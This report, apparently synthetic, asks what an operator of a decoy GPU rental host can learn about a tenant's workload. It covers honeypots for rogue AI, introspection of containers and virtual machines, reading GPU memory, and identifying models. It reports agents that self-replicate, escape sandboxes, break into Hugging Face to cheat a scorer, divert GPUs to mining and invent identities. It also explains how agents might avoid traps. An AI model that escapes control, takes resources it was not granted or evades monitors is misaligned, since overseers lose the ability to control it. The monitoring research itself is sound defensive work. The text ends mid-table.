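# What a decoy GPU rental host can learn about the workload a tenant runs on it

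## What is a decoy GPU host, and what might rent it?

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the chips also suit the arithmetic inside AI models, and most large models now run on them. Many people who need GPUs rent them by the hour. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives cloud prices of $1 to $2 an hour for one A100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip, and $5 to $8 an hour for two of NVIDIA's faster H100s.

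A decoy GPU host is a working GPU machine that somebody offers for rent to observe who rents it and what they run. Its operator most hopes to see an AI system acquiring computing power on its own. A trained AI model is stored as weights, a large file of learned numbers, and anyone with the file and enough GPU memory can run the model. An AI system operating beyond its developer's reach would therefore need either GPUs or access to a model that somebody else was already running. A cheap rental listing is one obvious source of GPUs.

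### Who controls a rented machine

In every rental, a host owns the machine, a platform lists it, and a tenant rents it. On a centralized cloud such as Amazon Web Services, one company is both host and platform. It runs the data centre, bills the customer and usually provides a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The company also controls the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines. The tenant controls only what happens inside the virtual machine. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, which documents a service that shields AI workloads from whoever operates the hardware, lists a malicious hypervisor and a privileged insider at the cloud provider among the threats.

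On Vast.ai, a peer-to-peer marketplace, hosts rent out their own machines. A host installs Linux, NVIDIA's drivers and the marketplace's hosting software, opens some network ports on the router, and sets a price and an end date. Once a tenant accepts the offer, the terms hold until that date and the host has to keep the machine running. The machine may be in a certified data centre, or it may be somebody's own PC. A host with several GPUs can rent them to different tenants, who then share the machine. The platform holds the tenant's account, and hosts have no established way to write to their tenants.

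Tenants don't learn much about hosts either. Testers for SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of GPU clouds, found that Vast.ai generally shows a machine's location but not who provides it. Their session ran in a container (an isolated group of processes that shares the host's operating system kernel) rather than a virtual machine. Customers can pay by credit card or through two cryptocurrency firms. However, according to its page *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, Vast.ai audits the ownership, source of funds and identity of the data-centre partners in its "Secure Cloud" tier, and has them sign a separate data processing agreement.

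A decoy is easiest to set up outside that tier, where anyone with a suitable machine can become a host without passing such an audit. On a centralized cloud, the company would have to run the decoy itself or agree to it, but it would start with more information because it has the customer's account and payment records as well as the machine.

### Honeypots and the LessWrong proposal

A decoy GPU host is a kind of honeypot, a trap that looks like something an intruder would want. Network defenders have used honeypots for decades. They set up a fake server or an unprotected login page and treat any contact as an alarm. *Honeypots for AI Agents* explains that this produces almost no false alarms, because a fake host has no legitimate use. It also suggests planting bogus credentials where a misbehaving AI agent would look for them.

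A GPU machine that is really for rent loses most of that advantage. Nearly everyone who rents it has an ordinary reason to, so the operator can't conclude anything from contact alone and has to learn about the workload itself.

AI developers also set honeypots for their own models. This is much easier than running a decoy on the open market, because the developer knows which model it is testing and what task the model has, while the decoy's operator doesn't initially know whether the tenant is an AI. Anthropic's Siren, described in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), gives the company's Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weak sandboxes (sealed-off test environments) with something useful left just outside. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent models looked or reached outside 21% to 32% of the time, and about 2% or less when their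 instructions described the sandbox and its rules.

Around the time Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Ozyrus posted *We need (a lot) more rogue agent honeypots* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The post proposed setting traps for runaway AI on the open internet. Ozyrus argued that a self-sustaining AI agent might already be gathering computing power somewhere, that the chance was small but growing, and that testing models before release could not settle the matter. The traps would be offers that were valuable to a fledgling rogue agent but "more or less useless for businesses or individuals".

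Most of the concrete examples came from Claude, which Ozyrus had asked for ideas for a "Cyberpunk story". They include cloud services with minimal verification, data centres that accept customers without questions, and underground marketplaces that sell processing time without identity checks. Ozyrus wanted to start the first traps early, to record a baseline while there were few agents. Later traps would range from crude to well hidden, and the kinds that drew visitors would indicate how capable the agents were. A public dashboard would combine the results into a "threat barometer". If a barometer that had shown little activity started moving a week after a company released a new open model, people would have a warning that was hard to dismiss.

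Of the lures on that list, cheap computing power probably fits the "useless for businesses or individuals" condition worst. Many people, including cryptocurrency miners, want cheap GPUs and would rather not show identification. An ordinary marketplace already takes cryptocurrency, so accepting it would not make an offer stand out to an AI. Loosening the checks further might well attract more unusual humans, leaving the operator with more innocent or merely shady tenants to sort through.

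Ozyrus acknowledged in the post that a superintelligent AI would recognise the traps, and that the most dangerous agents might have better ways to get what they need. But Ozyrus argued that progress may be slow enough for weaker rogue agents to come first, and that those are worth catching. The commenters worried more about publicity. One thought that naming existing honeypots would be extremely counterproductive, and another noted that the post could end up in a rogue AI's training data. Ozyrus answered that an operator can publish how often a trap gets visitors while hiding where it is and how it works, and that early agents that know about honeypots will waste effort on caution. Another commenter thought that even an ineffective honeypot might do some good, because an AI unsure whether it was inside one might treat humans more mercifully.

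The argument from caution conflicts with using the barometer to detect agents. If agents avoid suspiciously cheap offers because they have read about traps, the barometer stays at zero, just as it would if there were no such agents. A decoy GPU host has one advantage here because it is a real machine that does the work the tenant pays for, so there is no imitation service to detect.

### Why the question is live in 2026

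The rental prices above come from tests that Palisade Research published in May 2026. Air and colleagues gave AI agents a single prompt telling them to break into a server, take its login credentials, and install a working copy of a model and its agent software there. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%), and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

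Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs, but it mostly failed afterwards, at moving the model files across and getting the copy to answer. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 runs and completed the whole task in 29. So for this family of models, nearly all of the year's improvement came in moving a model onto an unfamiliar machine and starting it up. A tenant on a rented GPU has to do the same, which makes this breakdown more useful for thinking about rentals than the headline figure.

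Claude and GPT could not copy themselves because their weights stay with their developers, so they installed Qwen instead, an Alibaba model whose weights anyone can download. Qwen agents did copy their own weights. Starting from a single prompt, one of them spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. These were virtual machines that the researchers had obtained from commercial GPU providers. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that a simulator built on the measured rates produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. Palisade calls that an upper limit because the simulator assumes unlimited targets.

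The targets were weak. Each had one planted flaw, no defensive software and login credentials stored where a break-in would expose them, and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding GPU servers that are both reachable and exploitable. An agent with money could skip that search by renting a server. The Palisade experiments didn't test renting, but an earlier benchmark, RepliBench, tested some of the skills involved, including obtaining resources and deploying a model onto computing hardware. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks.

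There is less evidence that an AI would do any of this unasked. As Air and colleagues acknowledge, the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to the end of 2025, even though the measured ability had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. AIs have taken resources on a smaller scale, however. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* describes ROME, an experimental agent that diverted some of its training GPUs to mining cryptocurrency without being prompted to.

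The best-known incident came in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents it was testing for hacking skill escaped their sealed environment through a flaw in a software package server and, between July 11 and July 13, broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reports in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack, coordinating over a message board they had improvised, and that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat it.

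In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, the agents needed a base on the outside and got one by taking over an unsecured sandbox on the public internet instead of renting one. An agent that is good at hacking and has no budget may never look at a rental listing, so a decoy host could miss it.

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the OpenAI agent had not gone rogue but had cheated at its task. The disagreement is partly about what "rogue" means. This report uses "rogue AI" to mean an AI system that runs and acquires resources outside the control of anyone entitled to direct it. The Hugging Face agents acquired resources that nobody had authorised, but they were running in OpenAI's own evaluation, which OpenAI could have stopped.

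Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* notes that, of the incidents it compares from that summer, only the one involving the Hugging Face agents was a case of agents breaking out of containment. In the others, testers had given the models internet access, by mistake or on purpose. In one of those tests, an agent invented several identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Such an agent could probably also open a rental account under a made-up name.

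*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types. Two of them, breaking in (gaining unauthorised access to somebody's systems) and breaking out of containment, had already happened when Sourbut wrote in October. The other two, full escape and infiltrating an organisation from inside, were still hypothetical, though perhaps not far off. An AI that paid for its own GPU and ran there with nobody in charge would naturally count as a full escape. A decoy host is therefore mostly a trap for something that, as far as anyone knows, has not happened yet.

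### Five workloads and four tenants

What a host can learn depends heavily on which part of an AI system runs on it. An AI agent consists mainly of a model and a program that passes it instructions, carries out the commands it produces and feeds back the results. These two parts can run on different computers. The model may be doing inference, which produces outputs using finished weights, or it may be in training, which changes the weights through computation on data. Five arrangements cover most cases.

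| Workload | On the rented machine | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Model and agent | The weights, the software that runs them, and the agent program with its instructions | Nothing the system needs in order to keep running |
| Model only | The weights and a server that answers requests | The agent program, which sends text and gets text back |
| Agent only | The agent program, its instructions and its commands | The model, reached over the network |
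| Training or fine-tuning | Weights that change, and the data that changes them | Often the original data and the place where the result will run |
| Fragment | Some of the model's layers | The other layers, on other hosts |

Palisade's Qwen copies were of the first kind. Each had its own weights and agent software and needed nothing from outside once the transfer had finished. In the model-only case, the host's machine runs the model, while the agent software acts from a computer the host has never seen. In the agent-only case, the host runs the agent software and the model runs elsewhere. This barely needs a GPU, so a decoy that advertises GPUs should rarely see it. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adjusts an existing model. In the fragment case, the model is too big for one machine, so the tenant splits it into groups of layers. A host with a middle group receives and sends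 long lists of numbers, with no readable text in either direction.

Any of these could belong to one of four kinds of tenant. The first is an ordinary customer, who might be a student fine-tuning a small model or a company serving a chatbot. The second is a person running an agent for research, business or crime. That person may have told the agent to find and rent the machine itself, in which case an AI did the renting, but on a person's orders. Palisade's experiments fall here, and so would the self-spreading "AI worms" that Air and colleagues expect criminals and states to have reasons to deploy. The third is a thief with stolen weights, who needs somewhere to run a model that its developer never released. Like a rogue AI, the stolen copy is out of its developer's control, but a human is directing it, so it counts here as the thief's workload. The fourth is the rogue AI. All four could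 rent the same machine at the same price and load the same software, and telling them apart is a separate problem.

As of early December 2026, there is no known published case of a decoy GPU rental catching an autonomous AI. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) describes the closest case, a decoy from the security company Symantec that posed as an unprotected AI service rather than a machine for rent. In the summer of 2026, the decoy captured the full instructions of an attack agent that had human operators and was looking for other people's models to use for its reasoning.

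## What can the machine's owner read inside a container or virtual machine?

Symantec's decoy obtained an agent's full instructions because the agent sent them. A GPU tenant sends the machine's owner nothing, so the owner has to look into the rented environment from outside. How much the owner can see depends mainly on whether the tenant has rented a container, a virtual machine or a whole computer (bare metal).

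### Containers

Containers share the host's Linux kernel, so the kernel has to keep tenants apart, which it does with two features. Namespaces give each container its own list of processes, file tree and network connections, so a program can't see neighbouring containers. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much processor time and memory a container can use. Neither feature restricts the host's administrator, whose process list includes every program in every container.

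In *gpu-sentinel*, the developer lucavauda built a container by hand. On the host's disk, it was a folder holding the container's files and a configuration file, which specified the command to run, the user to run it as, and the environment variables (named settings that a program reads when it starts). In AI workloads, the start-up command often includes the name of the model to load, and the environment variables often include keys for outside services. The host also stores the image that the container came from, usually in layers: a base system, then added packages, then the tenant's own files.

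The host can also watch the container run. lucavauda did this with Falco, a security tool that monitors the system through eBPF, a Linux facility for running small programs inside the kernel. Falco recorded which programs started, what started them and which files they opened. It could also read the programs' environment variables, which several common Linux logging tools don't capture. The administrator can also copy a process's memory, which can expose the contents of a tenant's encrypted files, because a program has to decrypt data in memory before using it.

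Most rentals on Vast.ai are containers. According to the company's *Security FAQ*, each client works in an "unprivileged" Docker container, so an administrator inside the container lacks an administrator's powers on the host. The FAQ lists separate namespaces and cgroups, and isolation of networks, files and processes, as protection from other clients, but it lists no technical barrier against providers. It says provider security "varies significantly", from data centres with extensive physical security to individuals with less formal arrangements. It advises clients to choose vetted hosts, encrypt stored data, keep credentials off the machine and manage encryption keys elsewhere.

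Vast.ai's blog post *Running Private AI Models Without the Risk of Data Exposure* (2025) is more reassuring, describing the container as an isolated environment, separate from the host system. That description is fair for a program trying to get out of the container, but the host can still look in. The post also explains that stopping an instance leaves its data on the disk, while deleting the instance deletes the data, though deletion doesn't affect any copy the host has already made.

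The vetted hosts belong to the Secure Cloud tier, whose data centres need ISO 27001 certification and a Tier 3 or Tier 4 rating. ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and the rating mostly measures how well a data centre keeps running when equipment fails. Along with the audits and data agreements, these requirements give staff good reasons not to look at tenants' data and make it more likely that someone would notice if they did. However, an administrator in a certified data centre has the same technical access to a container as a hobbyist renting out a gaming PC.

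### Virtual machines and the semantic gap

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so the tenant's programs no longer appear in the host's process list. On a typical Linux host, the whole virtual machine appears as one large process. The owner still has access to the raw data, because the virtual disk is usually a file or volume in the host's storage, network traffic passes through the host, and the virtual machine's memory is a region of the host's memory.

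A Vast.ai host can probably read the memory of a virtual machine that a tenant rents. Vast.ai's host guide, *VMs*, explains that the machines run on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The usual management tool for KVM has a command that writes a guest's memory to a file, with an option to keep the guest running during the copy. Red Hat's *Creating a Dump File of a Guest Virtual Machine's Core* presents this command as a routine way to troubleshoot a misbehaving machine. When Vast.ai began renting out virtual machines in December 2024, it promised in *Announcing Virtual Machine Rental on Vast.ai* (2024) that hosts "cannot view someone else's VM". This may be true of what the company permits or what its hosting software displays, but it is hard to accept as a technical claim.

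Reading a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor is called introspection. Garfinkel and Rosenblum proposed it in 2003 as a way to catch intruders, and Fellicious, Reiser and Granitzer (2025), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis*, list the three properties of a hypervisor that make it work:

- Isolation: software in the guest can't reach or alter software in the hypervisor.
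- Inspection: the hypervisor can read the guest's processor state, all its memory and the state of its devices.
- Interposition: the hypervisor can step in when the guest performs certain operations, and can pause it.

The difficulty is working out what the bytes mean, a problem researchers call the semantic gap. Inside the guest, one command gets a list of running programs from the kernel. From outside, the owner has to find the kernel's first process record, know how many bytes into the record the name and identifier are, read them, and follow a pointer to the next record. The pointer is a virtual address, so the owner also has to translate it into a physical address using the guest's page tables. The records' location and layout change between kernel versions, so tools such as Volatility, a widely used memory analysis program, need a profile, a file describing the particular kernel's data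 structures. Vast.ai advertises the ability to modify the kernel as a benefit of its virtual machines, and a tenant who does so makes the owner's job harder.

The owner can read a lot when the tenant runs standard software. Fellicious and colleagues describe SSHKex, a tool that relies on knowing how OpenSSH (the usual program for logging in to a remote Linux machine) arranges its memory. SSHKex pauses the virtual machine twice per session to extract the session's encryption keys, then uses them to decrypt the recorded traffic. Its developers reported an average delay of about 50 milliseconds per connection. A similar method for web encryption works only when the analyst already knows the software, so it probably works better on a widely used model server, whose code anybody can study, than on an agent program that its user recently wrote. Plain text needs less reconstruction, and the owner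 may be able to read a prompt as soon as they find it, but following what an agent does from such fragments is harder.

The tenant is unlikely to notice being observed from outside the virtual machine. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) says researchers often choose outside observation partly because it is hard to detect from within the guest. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) says this is true even for intruders with full control of the guest's kernel. However, it adds that ordinary introspection fails on confidential virtual machines, where the hardware blocks the hypervisor from accessing the guest's memory.

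A large decoy on Vast.ai might not need introspection. Hosts don't have to offer virtual machines, and the guide currently advises hosts with several data-centre GPUs against it, because the GPUs communicate less well with one another inside a virtual machine. Large models often need several such GPUs, so a decoy built to attract these workloads would normally offer containers, where the host sees more with less work.

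### What the host can still read from the GPU

In a container rental, the NVIDIA driver runs on the host. While the tenant's program runs, the host can read the GPU's power, temperature, memory use and utilisation through NVML, NVIDIA's standard interface for this. Virtual machines usually get their GPU by passthrough instead. Virtuozzo's *Attaching host devices to virtual machines* explains that passthrough gives a whole physical card to one virtual machine, whose own driver operates it as if it were plugged directly into that machine. *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2026) names Google Cloud as a company that uses this method.

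To set up passthrough, the host attaches a placeholder driver, vfio-pci, to the card, as Cozystack's *Running VMs with GPU Passthrough* describes. NVIDIA's driver then no longer runs the card on the host, so the host loses its NVML readings. The tenant also gains control of settings the host would otherwise manage. On OctaSpace, another rental marketplace, tenants of virtual machines can change the GPU's clock speeds and power limit, according to its *Virtual Machines (KVM)*.

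The host can still read data on the card. A GPU connects to the rest of the computer over PCIe and exposes its control registers and memory through ranges of addresses called BARs. Anyone who can read those addresses on the host can read from the card without a driver. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) states that host administrators can freely read and change both the registers and the GPU's memory this way unless the GPU is in confidential computing mode. In that mode, the hardware isolates the tenant's data from the machine's owner.

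Gu and colleagues tested the claim about registers on an H100. Their program read the card's 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time, for a total of about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error code. With it on, 99.78% returned zero and only 1,042 returned a non-zero value. They didn't run a matching test on a tenant's GPU memory, so the claim about memory rests on their account of how the card works.

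The owner also has to interpret what they read. NVIDIA publishes very little about what the registers mean, and the data in GPU memory has no file names to identify it. The semantic gap is probably wider here than in main memory, where the owner can at least look up the structure of the Linux kernel. However, Gu and colleagues point out that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory for the GPU to work on them. For a tenant running a model, this includes the weights.

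An owner who copies a virtual machine's main memory at the right time could find parts of the tenant's model there, without reading the GPU's memory. Red Hat's memory dump also works on guests with passthrough devices, although it may then need an option that saves only the guest's main memory and processor registers. The dump doesn't include the GPU's memory, but the virtual machine holds code and data in main memory before sending them to the GPU, and Linux often leaves some of a model file there after a program loads it from disk. The owner would still have to work out which model the parts belong to.

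Some data can also outlast the rental. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) considered a cloud that moves a passthrough card from one virtual machine to the next. The physical server stays on, so the card keeps power and retains what the first tenant left in its memory. The second tenant could then read it. The work is ten years old, and a careful provider clears the card between customers, but a decoy's operator could skip that step and read the card's memory after the tenant leaves.

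### Google's scanner as a precedent

Google already offers introspection as a commercial service called Virtual Machine Threat Detection, which is built into its hypervisor and looks for cryptocurrency miners, rootkits (malware that hides inside the kernel) and other known malware. Google began with mining because attackers so often used compromised machines for it. Peacock, in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*, cites a Google report in which attackers had used 86% of compromised cloud machines to mine. Because the scan runs from the hypervisor, customers don't have to install a security program in every machine, where it would slow down their work and give intruders something to attack.

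Google Cloud scans a virtual machine's memory right after the customer creates it and every 30 minutes after that, without pausing it. The scanner collects application names, each process's processor use, hashes of memory pages, processor performance counters and information about the machine code that has run. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and identical data always gives the same hash. The scanner compares the hashes with those of known mining programs. It also applies YARA rules, which describe patterns to search for, such as the constants that a mining algorithm uses. These rules can detect a modified miner whose page hashes no longer match those on file.

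To detect rootkits, the scanner infers which operating system the guest is running, locates the kernel's code in memory and compares it with the expected hashes. The semantic gap is manageable here because most customers run well-known kernels. At least once a day, Google also makes a temporary copy of the virtual machine's disk and checks the executable files on it for known malware.

The service has several limits:

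- It can't scan Confidential VMs, Google's virtual machines with encrypted memory, and doesn't support machines with Arm processors.
- It can't scan disks whose encryption keys the customer supplies or manages, and it reads only three file-system formats.
- Rootkit detection covers only Linux, and mining detection covers Windows poorly.
- It depends on Google's own hypervisor, so nobody can run it on their own premises. On Amazon's cloud, Google offers only the disk scan.

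None of the inputs Google lists comes from GPU memory. Memory scans may also miss a program that starts and finishes between them, though its files may still be on the disk.

Google's service shows that a machine's owner can routinely read many tenants' memory without stopping their work. The operator of a decoy host could use the same method by replacing the mining signatures with the names and hashes of common model servers. But a match would only show that the tenant is running a model, as many ordinary customers do. Google's approach relies on a list of software that hardly any customer wants on their machine, and no such list exists for rogue AI.

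Google scans for the benefit of the customer, who receives the findings and can turn the service off. The service was optional when it launched and now starts automatically for organisations on the Premium plan. Google Cloud states that automated systems process the data and analyse only what they need to detect threats. A decoy's operator would read tenants' memory for its own purposes, which raises questions about contract terms that Google's arrangement largely avoids.

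### Bare metal

On bare metal, the tenant's operating system runs directly on the hardware, without a hypervisor. The owner normally still controls the network equipment, the power supply and the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that can restart the machine and read its sensors. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) reports, for example, that the monitoring system of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, collects such measurements every 10 seconds. Such data can show that a machine is busy, but it contains no files or prompts.

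Bare-metal rental appeals to tenants with secrets. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, report that the leading AI laboratories rent bare-metal clusters from "neoclouds", newer companies specialising in GPU rental. The laboratories generally allow these companies only read access to their own systems. Smaller customers may not get such terms. On one cluster that SemiAnalysis tested, the provider's own key gave full administrator rights on every machine without a password. An owner with such a key can see whatever the tenant's administrator sees, even without a hypervisor.

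Newer hardware can also expose the tenant's processes on bare metal, which normally hides them. NVIDIA's BlueField is a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system, and it can read the main computer's memory directly. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes Argus, software for the card that uses this memory to report each process with its command line and a hash of its program file, along with open files, network connections and containers. Argus works on bare metal, virtual machines and containers, and installs nothing on the computer it monitors. It overcomes the semantic gap by identifying the Linux kernel version and applying a memory map made for that version.

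NVIDIA argues that Argus doesn't violate privacy because it takes information only from kernel structures. This excludes most of what a tenant would consider content, such as prompts and weights. But Argus does collect command lines, which can contain passwords. NVIDIA also promotes Argus as a way to discover which AI software, models and agents are running, by comparing the hashes of container images with public repositories and a company's own inventory.

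A decoy operator would need a supported BlueField card in the required mode and a kernel that Argus recognises. According to the guide, administrators also need to change a memory setting in the main operating system if it blocks the card's reads, and on bare metal the tenant controls that system. Few hobbyists renting out a PC will have a BlueField, but big data centres increasingly will, since NVIDIA builds BlueField-4 into every compute tray of its Vera Rubin systems.

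### Who holds which view

On a centralized cloud, one company can have all of these views at once and link what it finds to a customer account. It may also learn a good deal without introspection. During tests in 2026, a provider's monitoring system mistakenly gave SemiAnalysis access to every tenant's data. Nanos and colleagues found GPU utilisation, storage use by directory, project names and the number of requests reaching tenants' model servers. The provider had been collecting this data routinely.

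On a marketplace, the host and the platform see different things. The host has administrator rights on the machine and can physically open it, but it sees only what happens there. The platform holds the tenant's account, knows which software template the tenant ordered, and has its own hosting software on the host's machine. It can also see when one account rents from ten hosts, which none of those hosts could find out alone. A lone decoy operator would therefore know much more about the workload than about the tenant. The tenant may also be a reseller. The monitoring data SemiAnalysis saw included "tenants of tenants", customers of a company that was itself renting the GPUs, and the owner of such a machine may have no direct relationship with the person using it.

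### When the tenant gets out

Isolation flaws can also let a tenant attack the host. In July 2025 one such flaw, CVE-2025-23266, became public in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. It let an attacker run code with elevated permissions and potentially take over the host from inside a container. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists its severity as 9.0 out of 10. According to Wiz, the security company that named the flaw NVIDIAScape, an attacker could then steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware.

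NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, but Nanos and colleagues still found vulnerable machines a year later, between April and July 2026. At several providers, their test broke out of its container and gained full control of the system underneath. That system was a virtual machine, so a second barrier remained, which they didn't try to break. They conclude that platforms relying on containers alone are much less secure than those that put every container inside a virtual machine.

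BlueField cards have a similar weakness. In their default mode, they trust the administrator of the main computer, who on bare metal is the tenant. SemiAnalysis found at least one machine where the tenant's side could reach the card's own system. Changes made there survive when the provider reinstalls the main computer, so the next tenant may inherit them. NVIDIA offers a stricter mode that blocks this access.

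Operators of decoy hosts have more reason than most to worry about a tenant taking over the host, because they hope to attract a capable hacker. The Claude agents in Palisade's experiments took full control of nearly every deliberately weak server they attacked. A tenant that takes over the host can read the operator's notes on it, delete the logs or plant false ones, and attack anyone sharing the machine. It would make sense for an operator to put the container inside a virtual machine, send the logs to another computer as they are written, and rent to one tenant at a time. The extra virtual machine needn't reduce what the operator can see, as long as the operator also controls the system inside it that runs the container.

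The table below assumes that confidential computing is off and that the isolation holds.

| Rental type | Readable with ordinary tools | Readable with special tools or more work | What the owner gets from the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Processes, start-up commands, environment variables, image layers, files, network connections | Process memory | NVML readings from the host's driver; raw registers and memory over PCIe |
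| Virtual machine with GPU passthrough | Disk contents, unless the tenant encrypts them; network traffic, much of it encrypted | Main memory, once the owner has reconstructed what it means | No NVML readings on the host; raw registers and memory over PCIe |
| Bare metal | Network traffic, power draw, management-controller readings | Little else, unless the owner has kept a login | Whatever sensor readings the management controller provides |
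| Bare metal with BlueField and Argus | The same as other bare metal | Processes, command lines, program hashes, open files, connections | The same as other bare metal |

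## Can the host tell which model is running?

A host that can read the tenant's files can easily identify a model that the tenant downloaded and left unchanged. The start-up command may include a name, but tenants can call their files anything, so the contents are better evidence. Anyone with access to two models' parameters can compare the weights or their hashes (*FIT-Print*, 2025). Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of each large file in a public repository, so the host can compute the same hash for the tenant's file and look it up. Two different files practically never share a SHA-256 hash, so a match identifies the tenant's file. Large models usually come in several files, and a match on any one of them is informative.

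The lack of a match means much less. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) notes that changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. Saving the same weights in another format does too. Hashing also works only on files, because the copy in GPU memory is rarely identical to the file byte for byte. The software that runs the model often joins arrays together or splits them between GPUs.

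Even if the host finds a match, it may end up with only an uploader's username and a file of unknown origin. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and cites an earlier finding that over 60% of the site's models have no documented parent.

### Reading the architecture from the file

When the hash doesn't identify the model, the host can still learn the model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its parts) from its files. Many developers publish weights in the safetensors format. Each file starts with a short header that gives the name, number format, shape and position of every tensor (an array of numbers) in the file. A separate configuration file normally gives the number of layers and other settings, and a tokenizer file specifies how the model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of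 words. GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, puts all of this in one file.

A host that knows the shapes of a model's matrices can count its parameters. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each layer has four attention matrices with about 151 million parameters in total, and three larger matrices with about 705 million. The model's 80 layers contain 68.5 billion parameters. The tables that convert tokens to numbers and back add another 2.1 billion, bringing the total to about 70.6 billion.

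However, different models can share an architecture. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have layers of exactly the same shapes, although Meta trained them separately. The header still distinguishes them, because Llama 2's tokenizer has 32,000 tokens and Llama 3's has 128,256. OpenLLaMA and Amber, from other developers, are harder to tell apart from Meta's Llama 7B because they copy its architecture, though their weights were trained independently. A tenant can also edit the configuration file's descriptive fields or rename the tensors, but the tensors' shapes must still fit the model's calculations.

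### What memory use can show

A host that sees only how much GPU memory is in use can learn far less about which model is running. Weights normally take up 16 bits (2 bytes) each, so those of a 70-billion-parameter model need 140 GB. Quantization, which stores weights less precisely to save space, reduces this to 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits, plus a little for scaling factors. But a 35-billion-parameter model at 8 bits or a 17.5-billion-parameter model at 16 bits also needs 35 GB, so the host can't distinguish them by memory use alone.

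A running model also needs working memory for the text it has already read. In each layer, it stores two lists of numbers per token, a key and a value, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. This store is the key-value cache, and its size is:

**bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens**

The 2 is for the key and the value. The heads are parallel copies of the attention mechanism, which the model uses to draw on earlier tokens, and the head dimension is how many numbers each head's key or value contains. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per number, it needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, or about 10.7 GB for a text of 32,768 tokens.

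At 16 bits, this model and one such text take about 151 GB, which fits on two 80 GB GPUs but leaves no room for a second text of that length. At 4 bits, the weights and the same cache take about 46 GB, and the tenant could serve many more users on the same machine. The total depends on the model, its precision, the length of the texts and the number of users, and many combinations give the same figure. Even the cache size per token doesn't identify a model, because different models can share it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B has the same number of layers and key-value heads and the same head dimension as Llama 3 70B, so its cache grows at the same rate.

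Model servers make the memory reading even less useful. vLLM, one of the most popular, reserves about nine-tenths of the GPU's memory when it starts and fills the space as requests arrive, so a small model and a large one can produce almost the same reading. The most a host can learn from memory use is that some models are too big to be running, since 140 GB of weights can't fit on one 80 GB card.

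### Tracing a modified model to its parent

Tenants often run modified models, which may be fine-tuned, pruned (with some weights or whole layers removed) or merged (by combining the weights of several models). The host can usually still identify the parent model. Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they share an architecture. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's trained weights and mostly changes them only slightly, so the new weights stay close to the parent's.

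*HuRef* uses a model's weights to test whether it was derived from another model. If all of a model's weights form one long vector, the vector's direction hardly changes once the original training has settled, even through further training. Adding a training term that forced the direction to change damaged the model. The similarity between two models' directions is close to 1 if one was derived from the other and close to 0 if they are unrelated. But some rearrangements of the weights change the direction without affecting what the model does, so HuRef instead compares products of weight matrices that stay the same under those rearrangements.

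A different approach is to run both models on the same inputs and compare their activations, the numbers that pass between their layers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, did this with 200 questions, using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA), which can compare models of different widths. They tested REEF against the two weight comparisons on known parent-child pairs and got these scores:

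| Modification | Direction of all weights | HuRef's matrix products | REEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 370 million tokens | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuning on 1.8 billion tokens | 0.025 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens | 0.010 | 0.226 | 0.996 |
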